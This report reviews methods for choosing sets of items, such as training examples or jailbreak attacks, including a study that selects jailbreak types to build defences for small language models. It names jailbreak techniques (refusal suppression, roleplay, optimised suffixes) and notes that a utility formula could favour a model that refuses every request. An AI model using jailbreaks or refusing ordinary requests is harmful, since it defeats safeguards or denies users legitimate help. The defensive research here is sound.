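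With a budget of 500 items, the differences were smaller. Shapley values averaged 0.820 accuracy across the eight datasets, and the best method, which Chi and colleagues designed to choose items jointly, averaged 0.828. Random choice came second on three datasets, ahead of every Shapley-type score. A large enough set may include most of what the model needs no matter how a developer chooses it.

In another experiment, Chi and colleagues tested whether ranking gets worse as items become interchangeable, by repeatedly moving each item's features towards the average of other items in its class. Between no averaging and full averaging, mean accuracy fell from 0.738 to 0.595 for sets chosen by Shapley value, from 0.720 to 0.590 for Banzhaf value, and from 0.706 to 0.597 for Beta Shapley. The direction agrees with the curvature bound, but Chi and colleagues did not calculate the curvature. Averaging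 also changes what a model can learn from any set, so some of the fall may not be due to ranking.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, set up an experiment in which some training data was redundant and some was complementary. A small language model had to apply three rules in turn, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. The training examples were divided into twelve groups. For any one task, two groups taught each of the three rules, and the other six were irrelevant. A useful set of three therefore needed one group for each rule.

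Heidari and colleagues trained models on different combinations of groups and fitted several surrogate models, which take little compute to predict a set's utility, to 177 of the results. They calculated Shapley values from each surrogate and took the three groups with the highest values. Those groups covered all three rules in 60 percent of cases with the best surrogate, but in only 20 percent with two others, a cubic regression and a kernel method. There were only 20 cases (ten tasks with two training seeds each), and the percentages varied with the number of results used for fitting. With fewer results, the cubic regression reached 75 percent, which no surrogate exceeded at any sample size.

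The Shapley values did identify useful data, since a random set of three groups would cover all the rules only about 4 percent of the time (8 of 220 possible sets). But two groups that teach the same rule should get nearly equal scores, as A and B did. If all six useful groups tied, picking three of them at random would cover the three rules 40 percent of the time, in the middle of the range Heidari and colleagues observed. Leave-one-out values were all zero, because every rule had a second group to teach it, so they didn't help in choosing groups.

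The cubic regression and the kernel method did much better when Heidari and colleagues used them to predict the utility of whole sets. The top-ranked set of four groups then covered all three rules in every case. Part of the improvement came from including a fourth group, because four groups picked at random from the six useful ones would cover the rules 80 percent of the time. Even so, both surrogates held enough information about combinations to find a complete set every time.

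## Methods that choose the whole set

The most reliable way to find the best set of $k$ attacks is to measure every set of that size. There are 210 ways to choose 4 attacks from 10, and 167,960 ways to choose 9 from 20.

For union success, a computer can often check every set using a record of the attacks' results. It can check all 142,506 sets of five from 30 attacks very quickly. Larger collections can take much longer. In *Finding Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) estimate that, at a millionth of a second per set, checking every set of 10 items from 100 would take about 200 days, and checking every set of 11 would take about four and a half years.

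Exhaustive search becomes impractical much sooner for defence utility. If building and testing one defence took an hour, choosing 4 attacks from 10 would take almost nine days, and choosing 9 from 20 would take 19 years.

### Greedy selection

Greedy selection builds the set one attack at a time. Zhou and colleagues apply it to jailbreaks as follows:

1. Start with the empty set.
2. Measure the utility of the current set with each remaining attack added to it.
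3. Keep the attack that gives the highest utility.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has $k$ attacks.

The first round takes $n$ measurements, the second $n-1$, and so on, so choosing $k$ attacks from $n$ takes $nk - k(k-1)/2$ in total. Choosing 4 attacks from 10 takes 34 measurements, and choosing 9 from 20 takes 144. At an hour per measurement, the first would take about a day and a half and the second six days.

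In the running example, greedy selection starts with A or B, which break the same eight requests. Suppose it starts with A. B would then add nothing, D would add one request and C would add three, so it picks C next and finds the best pair. Ranking by singleton gain also starts with A but never recalculates the other gains, so it picks B next.

One greedy run also gives an answer for every smaller budget, since the first three attacks it picks are its choice for a budget of three.

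### The 63 percent guarantee

If the utility is submodular, never falls when an attack is added, and is zero for the empty set, then the greedy set has at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the utility of the best set of the same size. Tian and colleagues credit this result to a 1978 paper by Nemhauser and colleagues.

The proof tracks the gap between the utility of the best set and the utility of the set chosen so far.

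1. Adding all $k$ attacks in the best set to the current set would close the gap, because the result contains the best set and extra attacks never lower the utility.
2. Under diminishing returns, those $k$ attacks cannot add more together than the sum of what each would add separately. Their separate gains therefore add up to at least the gap, and at least one of them closes $1/k$ of it.
3. Greedy selection adds the attack with the largest gain, so each step leaves at most $1-1/k$ of the gap.

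The gap starts at $v(S_k^\star)$, so after $k$ steps

$$v(S_k^\star) - v(S_{\text{greedy}}) \ \le\ \Bigl(1-\frac{1}{k}\Bigr)^k v(S_k^\star)\ \le\ \frac{1}{e}\,v(S_k^\star).$$

The guarantee is a little better for small budgets, at 75 percent for two attacks and 67 percent for five. Ranking by singleton gain guarantees only 20 percent for five attacks when the curvature is 1.

The guarantee for two attacks cannot be improved. Suppose one attack breaks requests 1 to 4, another breaks 5 to 8, and a third breaks 1, 2, 5 and 6. Each breaks four requests, so greedy selection may start with the third. Either of the others then adds only two more, for a total of 6, whereas the first two attacks together break all 8.

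### When ranking beats greedy selection

Greedy selection can do worse than a ranking, even on union success. Here are four attacks and 12 requests.

| Attack | Requests broken | Number | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 to 6 | 6 | 3.33 |
| Q | 7 to 12 | 6 | 3.67 |
| G | 1 to 4, and 7 to 9 | 7 | 2.5 |
| H | 1 to 4, 7, 8 and 10 | 7 | 2.5 |

With a budget of two, ranking by singleton gain picks G and H, which together break 8 requests. Greedy selection starts with G or H and then adds Q, for a total of 10. Ranking by Shapley value picks P and Q, which break all 12. G and H have low Shapley values because they share every request they break with at least one other attack.

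In the running example, greedy selection broke 11 requests and ranking by Shapley value broke 8, but neither method is always better. A team that has the resources should try both and keep the better set. Comparing the two sets takes no further testing for union success, and one extra measurement for defence utility if the team already has Shapley values.

Greedy selection fails here because it never drops an attack it has picked. G is a best choice for a budget of one, but the best pair doesn't include it.

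### Attacks that are useful only together

The 63 percent guarantee requires diminishing returns, so it does not cover complementary attacks. Suppose a developer is building a defence and measures utility by how many test prompts the model learns to refuse. Training on attack W teaches the model to refuse 10 prompts. Training on U alone or V alone teaches it nothing, but training on both teaches it to refuse 30 other prompts.

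With a budget of two, greedy selection takes W first. Neither U nor V alone then adds anything, so the final set is worth 10, while U and V together are worth 30. If W taught the model to refuse only one prompt, greedy selection would still take it first and get one thirtieth of the optimum. Ranking by Shapley value finds the best pair, because U and V split the credit for their 30 prompts and score 15 each, while W scores 10.

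Greedy selection can find a complementary pair of attacks when one of them is worth choosing on its own, but it has difficulty when neither is. In the invented defence described earlier, attack E was as good alone as any other attack, and having E in the set raised G's gain from 8 points to 24. If greedy selection starts with E, it adds G next and finds the best pair.

Statisticians have studied the same problem in regression, where they ask which $k$ data points would change a result most if they were removed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, describe two ways in which the effects of separate removals fail to add up. The first is amplification. If two identical points lie far from the rest of the data, removing one may barely move the fitted line, because the other still holds it in place. Removing both can move it a long way. For $c$ copies of a point,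 the effect of removing them all is

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-c\,h}$$

times the effect of removing one, where $h$ is the point's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly it pulls the line towards itself. With two copies and a leverage of 0.4, removing both has six times the effect of removing one. Duplicate attacks are redundant for union success, but duplicate points in a regression can be strongly complementary.

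The second is cancellation, in which removing one point undoes part of the effect of removing another, much as one attack can interfere with another in a defence. Ranking points by their separate effects can fail in both cases. Hu and colleagues study an alternative they call adaptive greedy selection, which refits the model after each removal and rescores the remaining points. It follows the same steps as the greedy method above.

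Hu and colleagues prove that in their linear regression setting, re-scoring finds the best pair despite cancellation, provided that the most influential single point belongs to that pair. Amplification can break this condition, in which case re-scoring first removes a point outside the best pair and later steps cannot restore it. In their tests on real data, which included a regression, a classification task and a small neural network, re-scoring found more influential sets on average than a one-time ranking at every set size. The tests did not compare either method with the best possible sets.

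Konrad and Kuschnig found a way to calculate the best sets exactly for one kind of regression. They show that removing a set $S$ changes the slope of the line by

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S} w_i}{T-\sum_{i\in S} c_i},$$

where $w_i$ and $c_i$ are fixed numbers for each data point and $T$ is the sum of all the $c_i$. Each removal changes the top of the fraction and shrinks the bottom, which magnifies the effect of the other removals.

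For example, let $T=12$. One point has $w=3$ and $c=1$, and two others each have $w=2$ and $c=4$. Removing only the first point changes the slope by 3/11, or 0.27, and removing only one of the others changes it by 2/8, or 0.25. Greedy selection therefore removes the first point and then one of the others, for a total change of 5/7, or 0.71. Removing the other two points instead would change the slope by 4/4, or 1.

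Konrad and Kuschnig find the best set by ranking the points repeatedly, with scores that change each round. Their method gives each point the score $w_i+\eta c_i$, starting with $\eta=0$, and takes the top $k$. It then sets $\eta$ to the change in slope that this set produces, and repeats until the set stays the same. In the example, the first round picks the same pair as greedy selection, so $\eta$ becomes 0.71. The scores are then 3.71 for the first point and 4.86 for each of the others, so the second round picks the best pair, and the third round picks it again.

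Konrad and Kuschnig prove that this procedure always ends at a best set. It usually took about three rounds, and choosing 100,000 points from a million took less than a fifth of a second. The procedure works because the effect is a ratio of two sums, a form that neither union success nor defence utility generally has.

Exact answers for seven randomised trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households) show how well greedy selection does on real data. In most cases it came close to the largest effect that removing people could have, even when it chose different people from those in the best set. But in a trial in Mongolia, the best set for lowering the estimated effect of the loans changed abruptly as its size grew. Greedy selection had to keep its earlier choices, so it fell further behind as it removed more people.

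### Swaps and look-ahead

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, suggest adding deletions and exchanges to greedy selection so that it can undo a poor early choice. In the simplest version, the team runs greedy selection, then tries replacing each chosen attack with each unchosen one. It keeps the best replacement if that raises the utility, and repeats until no replacement does.

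With attacks P, Q, G and H, greedy selection ends with Q and either G or H. Replacing G or H with P gives the best pair. Swaps also help in the defence example, where greedy selection ends with W and either U or V. Replacing W with whichever of U and V is missing raises the utility from 10 to 30.

But suppose another attack like W taught the model to refuse 10 further prompts. Greedy selection would take both attacks, for a utility of 20. Replacing one of them with U or V would lower the utility to 10, so no single swap would lead to the best pair.

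Another fix, look-ahead, handles this case. At each step, the team measures every pair of attacks and adds the best pair, so it finds U and V immediately. The team could still miss three attacks that are useful only when all three are present.

| Method | Measurements for 4 of 10 | Measurements for 9 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 34 | 144 |
| Greedy selection and one round of swaps | 52 | 232 |
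| Adding two attacks at a time | 73 | 566 |
| Exhaustive search | 210 | 167,960 |
| Full look-ahead over all budgets | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

The count for swaps leaves out sets that greedy selection measured in its last round. With an odd budget, the two-at-a-time method adds a single attack at the end.

The last row is the dynamic programming method of Chi and colleagues, which requires the utility of every possible set and searches for the order with the highest average utility over all budgets. With P, Q, G and H, greedy selection breaks 7, 10, 12 and 12 requests as the budget grows from one to four. Starting with P and then Q breaks 6, 12, 12 and 12, which is a higher average. Chi and colleagues suggest exploring limited look-ahead to make such planning practical.

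### When attacks have different prices

When the budget limits total cost instead of the number of attacks, greedy selection needs to consider how many new requests each attack breaks per unit of cost. Suppose attack A breaks 40 of 100 requests and costs 100 units, while attack B breaks 30 and costs 50 units. Greedy selection picks B first because it breaks 0.6 requests per unit, compared with 0.4 for A. If 20 of the requests B breaks are also among A's 40, adding A breaks only 20 more requests for its 100 units, and a cheaper attack may be the better next choice.

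Liu and colleagues' AutoAE method applies this rule to attacks on image classifiers. These attacks improve an altered image step by step, so the number of steps measures how much computation they use. In each round, AutoAE considers every attack at several lengths and adds the attack and length that increase union success the most per step. It stops when nothing increases union success or when the next addition would exceed the limit on total steps. Finally, if the set contains the same attack more than once, AutoAE keeps only the longest version.

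Liu and colleagues prove that the chosen set reaches at least $1-1/e$ of the best union success possible with the number of steps it uses, which may be well below the limit. Suppose the limit is 100 steps, one attack breaks 2 images in one step, and another breaks 90 but needs all 100 steps. The rule adds the first because it breaks more images per step, and the second no longer fits. A simple precaution is to compare the final set with the best single attack that fits the budget.

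Liu and colleagues ran 11 candidate attacks on 5,000 images and recorded the results, so that AutoAE could calculate the union success of any combination without running it. They built one set for each of two common ways of limiting how much an attack may change an image. To build the sets, they used two fairly weak classifiers, ranked 49th and 14th on their RobustBench leaderboards. They then tested the sets, unchanged, on 45 leading defended models from the January 2022 leaderboards.

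AutoAE's sets did at least as well as the existing ones, including Croce and Hein's hand-built AutoAttack, on all but one of the 45 models. On 29 models they found a lower robust accuracy than anyone had reported before. In 22 of these the drop was less than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest was 3.3 points. This fits the earlier evidence that the best single attack on an image classifier often finds nearly all the errors that a set would find, so a better set can add little. But the automatic method matched experts' choices with much less human effort, and its sets worked on stronger models than the ones used to build them.

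Liu and colleagues built a set specifically for the top-ranked model and reported that the model's robust accuracy fell to 46.3 percent, compared with 66.5 percent under the general set. They do not explain why this drop was so much larger than any in the main test. They warn that AutoAE may do badly if the candidate attacks are too similar, or if the model used to build the set is so weak that every attack succeeds.

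### Searching with a surrogate model

A surrogate model lets a team compare many sets after measuring only some of them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a sample of sets and measure the utility of each.
2. Fit a model that predicts utility from a list of ones and zeros showing which attacks are in the set.
3. Use the model to search for the set with the highest predicted utility.
4. Measure that set, and preferably several close rivals, before relying on the prediction.

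The last step matters because a search for the highest prediction favours sets whose predictions are too high. Even if the errors are small on average, the chosen set is likely to have an unusually large overestimate.

The surrogate also has to represent interactions between attacks. Chi and colleagues show that if the surrogate adds up a fixed weight for each attack, choosing greedily by its predictions is the same as ranking by those weights. In the running example, the best additive fit still scores A and B higher than A and C.

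Zhou and colleagues tested how many measurements a surrogate needs in a real setting, with ten attacks and defences built by adversarial training of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model. After fitting on 50 sets, the surrogate explained 78 percent of the variation in utility among sets it had not seen. Fitting on 150 sets raised this to 83 percent, and adding another 50 did not improve it. The average error was then about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, large enough to rank two good sets in the wrong order.

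A surrogate is a poor choice for a single small budget. Exhaustive search for the best 4 of 10 attacks takes 210 measurements, barely more than the 200 that Zhou and colleagues suggest for the surrogate, and greedy selection takes 34. A surrogate is more useful for larger collections, or when the team also wants Shapley values or answers for several budgets. The team can also measure all the sampled sets at once, whereas each round of greedy selection has to wait for the previous one.

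### Predicting utility from coverage

Chi and colleagues designed a surrogate that predicts the utility of a set of training data and has the same form as union success. It links a training example to a test example if they have the same label and are sufficiently similar. The predicted utility of a set is the share of test examples linked to at least one training example in it. Training examples play the role of attacks, and each one "breaks" the test examples linked to it.

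To set its similarity threshold, the method tries several values, uses each to predict the accuracy of models trained on random sets of examples, and keeps the one whose predictions are closest to the measured accuracies. Greedy selection then chooses the training examples. Because predicted utility has diminishing returns, the chosen set's predicted utility is guaranteed to be at least 63 percent of the highest possible. This guarantee extends to real accuracy, with a small loss, only if the predictions are close to real accuracy for every set, which Chi and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in practice.

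The predictions had a mean squared error of 0.019, against 0.089 for an additive model. A small neural network, which can represent interactions but has no built-in assumption about coverage, did worse than both, at 0.124. This suggests that the coverage assumption itself helped when there were few measurements to learn from.

The advantage was clearest for small budgets. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the coverage method reached 80 percent accuracy with 25 training examples, while the other methods needed nearly twice as many. With 500 examples its average lead was under one percentage point.

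Chi and colleagues also used a version of the method to choose 10,000 instructions from 200,000 for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. The fine-tuned model averaged 63.9 percent on three standard tests, compared with 62.9 percent for scoring each instruction separately and 62.8 percent for choosing at random. The one-point gain over individual scoring is small, but individual scoring beat random choice by only 0.1 points.

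### Keeping a score for each test item

NASH, by Tian and colleagues, keeps a separate Shapley value for each item on every test example instead of one number per item. It does this because Shapley values are a better guide to single test examples than to average accuracy.

Let $\phi_{a,b}$ be the Shapley value of item $a$ for test example $b$. NASH looks for the set that maximises

$$\sum_{b}\Bigl[1-\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_{a\in S}\phi_{a,b}\Bigr)\Bigr],$$

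and builds it greedily. The exponential gives diminishing returns on each test example, so an item gets little credit for helping where the set already does well. The number $\lambda$ controls how quickly the returns diminish. When it is close to zero, the method becomes ordinary ranking by Shapley value.

In the running example, A and B each score one half on requests 1 to 8 because they share the credit. C scores 1 on each of its three requests, and D scores 1 on its only request. With $\lambda=2$, A is worth 5.06 at the start and C is worth 2.59, so NASH chooses A. B would then add 1.86 while C would still add 2.59, so NASH chooses C and finds the best pair. With $\lambda=1$, B would add 1.91 and C 1.90, so NASH would choose B and make the same mistake as ranking.

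The separate scores require no extra training runs. To estimate ordinary Shapley values, developers already train models on many sets and test each model on every example, so they only need to keep the individual results. The selection is also fast, taking about 53 seconds to choose 10,000 items from 20,000 with scores for 5,000 test examples.

Tian and colleagues compared NASH with ranking by Shapley value, random choice and, in the larger tests, several other scoring methods. The tasks ranged from small classification problems to fine-tuning the older language models BERT and Llama 2. NASH gave the highest accuracy at every set size in their main tests, and usually did in additional tests on other datasets. It also kept its advantage over ranking when they deliberately mislabelled some of the training data, the situation in which ranking by Shapley value works best.

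Further tests by Tian and colleagues supported both parts of the method. Replacing the exponential with a plain sum lowered accuracy, and two other formulas with diminishing returns were more accurate than the sum but less accurate than the exponential. Replacing the Shapley value with scores that give most weight to large sets, as leave-one-out does, gave poor results even with the exponential. NASH beat ranking over a wide range of values for $\lambda$, so the choice of $\lambda$ seems to matter less on real data than in the four-attack example.

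A developer could use the same method to choose attacks for a defence, by recording which test prompts each defended model refuses. The main risk would be complementary attacks. Two attacks each get a Shapley value of one half for a prompt whether either one is enough to teach the model to refuse it or the model needs both. NASH treats these cases alike, and its formula assumes that the second attack adds less than the first. With U, V and W and $\lambda=2$, NASH picks U or V first and then W, for a utility of 10, while ranking by the same Shapley values would pick U and V, for a utility of 30.

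## An experiment on jailbreak attacks and model defences

In July 2026, Zhou and colleagues compared ranking jailbreak attacks one by one with selecting them jointly. Their method, A-MESS (Minimal Effective Attack-Subset Selection), chooses a set greedily or by searching the predictions of a surrogate model. In the study, $v(S)$ is the defence utility of the attacks in $S$.

The ten types of attack were Base64, roleplay, prefix injection, refusal suppression, JSON format, affirmative prefix, past tense, low-resource language, style transfer and optimised suffix. Zhou and colleagues applied them to harmful requests from two public lists, JailbreakBench and SorryBench. They ran three experiments, each on a different small open-weight model.

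| Model | Defence | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | In-context defence | Does an attack's success rate predict how useful it is for a defence? |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adversarial training | Can a surrogate model predict the utility of a set? |
| Ministral-3-8B | In-context defence | Which method chooses the best set of two or four attacks? |

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced in-context defence, which puts example refusals in the model's prompt. One or two examples were enough to cut the success rate of an optimised-suffix attack on Llama 2 from 21 percent to zero. The examples used harmful requests with no jailbreak in them, whereas Zhou and colleagues used prompts produced by the chosen attacks.

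Adversarial training changes the model's weights and takes far more computing. Zhou and colleagues cite *HarmBench* (2024) for this defence. One training run in that paper took 16 hours on a machine with eight A100 chips. At that rate, training a model on every set of ten attacks would take almost two years. The HarmBench team's trained model resisted every attack they tried better than before, but it resisted some much less than others. The team suggested that developers may need to train on several diverse attacks.

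Zhou and colleagues measured 300 of the 1,024 possible sets for Qwen2.5-7B. They used the results to fit and test the surrogate described earlier, but did not report a chosen set for this model. Their evidence about selection therefore comes from simulated utilities and from Ministral-3-8B.

### Attack success and defence utility

On Llama-3-8B, Zhou and colleagues measured how often each type of attack succeeded with no defence in place. They then built ten in-context defences, each from one type of attack, and measured the utility of each. Success rates were a poor guide for defenders, because ranking the attacks by success rate and by the utility of the resulting defence gave a Spearman correlation of only 0.215. A Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement,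 was 0.190, which means that about 60 percent of pairs of attacks came in the same order in both rankings, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

| Attack | ASR with no defence | Rank by ASR | Utility of a defence built from it | Rank by utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 62% | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Refusal suppression | 27% | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Roleplay | 0% | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

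Roleplay never broke the undefended model, but it made the second-best defence. The examples in an in-context defence show the model how to refuse, and a prompt can do that even if the model would have refused it without the defence. Wei and colleagues' defence worked even though its examples contained no jailbreaks.

The changes in rank look larger than the changes in utility. The optimised suffix fell six places, but its utility was only 0.058 below the winner's. Seven attacks lie within that range, so neighbours in the ranking differ by about 0.01 on average. If utility were simply the share of 200 test prompts that the defended model refused, each measurement would have a standard error of about 0.024, and a second round of tests could easily reorder the attacks. Zhou and colleagues give no error bars for these utilities.

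Noise of this kind pulls a rank correlation towards zero, so the true correlation between success rate and defence utility may be stronger than 0.215. Ten attacks are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If we treat them as a random sample of possible attacks, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 0.75. The experiment gives a defender no reason to rely on success rates, but it doesn't rule out that they are fairly informative.

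The reported results lack a useful control, a defence built from plain harmful requests like Wei and colleagues' original version. If that defence also had a utility of about 0.87, the choice of attack would hardly matter on this model.

Maple and colleagues found an overlap problem between settings of a single attack, and the ten types are also broad enough for it to matter here. The optimised suffix category, for instance, draws on three published methods, and a defence built from one might not stop the others.

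### Ninety simulated utilities

Measuring how far a chosen set falls short of the best set of the same size requires knowing the utility of every set of that size. Zhou and colleagues therefore generated 90 artificial utilities, each for a collection of 20 imaginary attacks, and calculated the value of all 1,048,576 possible sets from each collection. These simulations used no prompts or language models.

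The experiment used 90 generated utilities, 30 of each of three kinds. The simplest kind gives each attack a single strength and combines the strengths of the attacks in a set. The second gives each attack a profile of what it covers and scores a set by how much its attacks cover together. The third starts from a base value for each attack and adds variation specific to the set. All 90 utilities also have diminishing returns, a small bonus for variety, and interactions that make some pairs of attacks redundant or complementary.

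Zhou and colleagues score each method by its normalised gain. If $S_k$ is the set the method chose and $\bar v_k$ is the average utility of random sets of size $k$, then

$$\mathrm{NG}_k = \frac{v(S_k)-\bar v_k}{v(S_k^\star)-\bar v_k}.$$

The best set has a normalised gain of 100 percent, a set that matches the random average has zero, and a set below that average has a negative value. In the running example, the best pair breaks 11 requests and random pairs break 8.67 on average. The top two attacks by success rate break 8, which is a normalised gain of −29 percent.

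These are the averages over the 90 utilities, in percent:

| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by singleton gain | 100.0 | 53.1 | 46.7 | 37.8 | 31.5 |
| Ranking by leave-one-out value | 34.0 | 36.5 | 44.8 | 57.3 | 63.8 |
| Ranking by exact Shapley value | 65.4 | 61.1 | 67.0 | 68.5 | 69.3 |
| Ranking by estimated Shapley value | 59.7 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
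| Greedy selection | 100.0 | 85.5 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 82.7 |
| Search with a surrogate | 59.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 84.5 |

Ranking by singleton gain picks the best attack for a budget of one but gets worse as the budget grows, because it measures only what each attack would add to an empty set. Between budgets of five and nine, the average utility of its sets rose by 0.086, compared with 0.118 for random sets and 0.140 for the best sets. The sixth to ninth attacks in the ranking probably overlapped heavily with the first five.

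Leave-one-out measures the gain from adding each attack to the other 19, so it is a worse guide for small sets than for large ones.

The Shapley value averages over sets of every size, so its performance changes much less with the budget. It stays between 61 and 70 percent because it reflects an attack's average overlap with others, while selection depends on its overlap with the attacks already chosen. More accurate Shapley values would not have helped much, since the surrogate's estimates did at most six points worse than the exact values and slightly better at a budget of nine.

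Greedy selection stayed above 82 percent because it recalculates the gains after every choice, though it can't undo an early pick. Searching with a surrogate did poorly at a budget of one but overtook greedy selection at a budget of nine. The poor result at one was probably because very few of the sets used to fit the surrogate were that small.

Normalised gain makes these differences look large because it subtracts what a random set would achieve. Without that subtraction, the best sets of nine had an average utility of 0.885, compared with 0.845 for greedy selection, 0.816 for exact Shapley ranking, 0.733 for singleton ranking and 0.666 for random choice. Shapley ranking reached 92 percent of the best possible utility, which some teams would find good enough.

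The more serious limitation is that Zhou and colleagues built the interactions into the simulation. If they had made every utility additive, ranking by any exact score would have reached 100 percent at every budget, and with stronger interactions it could have done worse. The simulation compares methods under one set of assumptions about how attacks interact, so it can't show that real attacks interact in the same way or to the same degree. Separate results for each of the three kinds of utility would have helped, but the published figures combine all 90.

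The utilities with variation specific to each set are especially hard to interpret. With so many possible sets of nine, the best will tend to be one that happened to receive a large bonus, which no score for individual attacks could predict. In a real test, a difference that was unique to one set and followed no pattern would look like noise, and a developer would be right to ignore it.

### Choosing two or four attacks for Ministral-3-8B

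The third experiment used a real model and a utility with two parts. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the model's developers made it by removing parts of a larger model, Mistral Small 3.1, and training what remained to imitate the original. Zhou and colleagues scored each defence with the weights introduced earlier:

$$v(S) = 0.8\,R(S) + 0.2\,H(S).$$

Here $R(S)$ is the fall in attack success as a fraction of its level with no defence, so a defence that halves attack success scores 0.5. $H(S)$ is the share of harmless requests that the model still answers, measured on *XSTest* (2023), a small hand-written set of safe prompts for detecting when a model refuses too readily. The undefended model had a utility of 0.196, which means it answered 98 percent of the harmless requests.

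In the results, the ten attacks are numbered 0 to 9. The normalised gains below are calculated assuming that the A-MESS sets are the best possible.

| Method | Two attacks | Utility | Normalised gain | Four attacks | Utility | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five random sets | – | 0.618 | 0% | – | 0.534 | 0% |
| Ranking by ASR | 1, 8 | 0.572 | −20% | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 0.861 | 81% |
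| Ranking by singleton gain | 2, 4 | 0.538 | −34% | 0, 2, 4, 5 | 0.545 | 3% |
| Ranking by leave-one-out value | 2, 8 | 0.645 | 11% | 2, 7, 8, 9 | 0.562 | 7% |
| A-MESS, greedy or surrogate | 1, 2 | 0.854 | 100% | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 0.940 | 100% |

Choosing a pair of attacks by their individual scores can give a much lower utility than choosing them greedily. Greedy selection starts with the best single attack, so unless there was a tie, it must have started with attack 2, the only member of its pair that singleton ranking also chose. The next best single attack was attack 4, and adding it to attack 2 gave a utility of 0.538. Adding attack 1 instead gave 0.854, although attack 1 was not among the four best single attacks.

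At this budget, ranking by singleton gain and ranking by success rate both did worse than the average random pair. That average is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs. If the utilities of individual pairs had a standard deviation of 0.15, the average would have a standard error of 0.067, which is larger than the shortfall for success rate and not much smaller than the shortfall for singleton gain.

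The random sets of four attacks had an average utility 0.084 lower than the random sets of two. With five draws at each size, this could also be chance, or it could mean that some attacks interfere with others when a developer combines them in one defence. In the table, utility also fell from 0.645 for attacks 2 and 8 together to 0.562 when attacks 7 and 9 were added. If that fall is real, extra attacks can make this defence worse, and the 63 percent guarantee for greedy selection does not apply to it. In the simulated utilities, by contrast, larger random sets were better on average at every budget reported.

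### What the comparison leaves out

Ranking by success rate did badly with two attacks but much better with four. Three of its four attacks were also in the A-MESS set, and it achieved 89 percent of that set's improvement over no defence. It needed no measurements of defence utility, while singleton gain and leave-one-out each need 11 and did far worse. This fits poorly with a simple reading of the Llama-3-8B result, in which success rate looked like a weak guide for defenders. However, the strong result comes from one set on one model and could be luck.

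The table has no row for ranking by Shapley value. This is a significant gap, because the Shapley value was the best of the three individual scores in the simulations at every budget from three to nine, and Zhou and colleagues present AttackSHAP, their estimate of it, as a main part of their method. They could have estimated the Shapley values without further tests, because they had already fitted a surrogate for Ministral-3-8B that could predict the utilities of all 1,024 sets of the ten attacks. The experiment therefore shows that A-MESS found better sets than success rate and the two weaker scores did, but it leaves open whether A-MESS would have beaten ranking by Shapley value.

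The table also has no row for exhaustive search. Zhou and colleagues write that A-MESS selected the highest-utility set at both budgets, but the table establishes this only among the sets it lists. Ten attacks form 45 possible pairs, and greedy selection already measures 19 sets to choose a pair. Measuring all 45 pairs would have shown whether attacks 1 and 2 are the best pair, and given the exact average for random selection instead of an estimate from five draws.

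The utility formula's weight of 0.2 on harmless requests is too low to rule out a model that refuses every request. Such a model has $R=1$ and $H=0$, for a utility of 0.80. That is higher than seven of the ten utilities in the table, including those of all the random, singleton and leave-one-out sets. Most developers would consider this model useless, and a developer who cares about ordinary users would need a larger weight or a fixed limit on refusals.

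The published utilities do not separate the two parts, but the formula gives a minimum for each. For the best set of four, attack success must have fallen by at least 92 percent and the model must have answered at least 70 percent of the harmless requests, which are both good results. For the best pair, the minimums are 82 percent and 27 percent, so the model could have refused almost three quarters of the harmless requests. Comparisons between sets are uncertain in the same way. The A-MESS set of four beat the one chosen by success rate by 0.078, which could come from a further ten-point fall in relative attack success, from answering 39 percent more of the harmless requests, or from a mixture of the two.

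### Choosing and reporting on the same measurements

Zhou and colleagues kept test prompts out of the examples used in the defences, so no defended model could do well just because it had been given the test. But they used the same measured utilities to choose the A-MESS sets and to report how good those sets were, which tends to make a chosen set look better than it is.

Each measured utility is the true utility plus some error, which depends on the test prompts, the examples in the defence and any randomness in the model's answers. Picking the highest measurement favours sets that are good and also sets that were lucky. Decision analysts call the result the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write $\hat v$ for measured utility, $\hat S$ for the set with the highest measurement and $S^\star$ for the set that is truly best.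 Then

$$\hat v(\hat S)-v(\hat S)\ \ge\ \hat v(S^\star)-v(S^\star),$$

because $\hat S$ has at least as high a measurement as $S^\star$ and at most as high a true utility. If measurements are right on average, the right-hand side averages zero, so the chosen set's overestimate is zero or more on average.

The size of the bias depends on how many options there are and how close they are in quality. With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the winner's expected overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with ten it is 1.54. When greedy selection picks its fourth attack out of ten, it compares seven sets, which corresponds to 1.35 standard deviations. If the error in each measured utility had a standard deviation of 0.03, the winner would look about 0.04 better than it was, which is half the lead that the A-MESS set of four had over the set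 chosen by success rate.

The other rows in the table do not have this bias, so the comparison is tilted towards A-MESS. Nobody looked at the utilities of the random sets or the success-rate sets before choosing them. Singleton rankings use the measured utilities of single attacks, and leave-one-out rankings use those of the collection with one attack missing. An error in these measurements can help an attack into the top two or four, but it does not carry over to the measurement of the final set.

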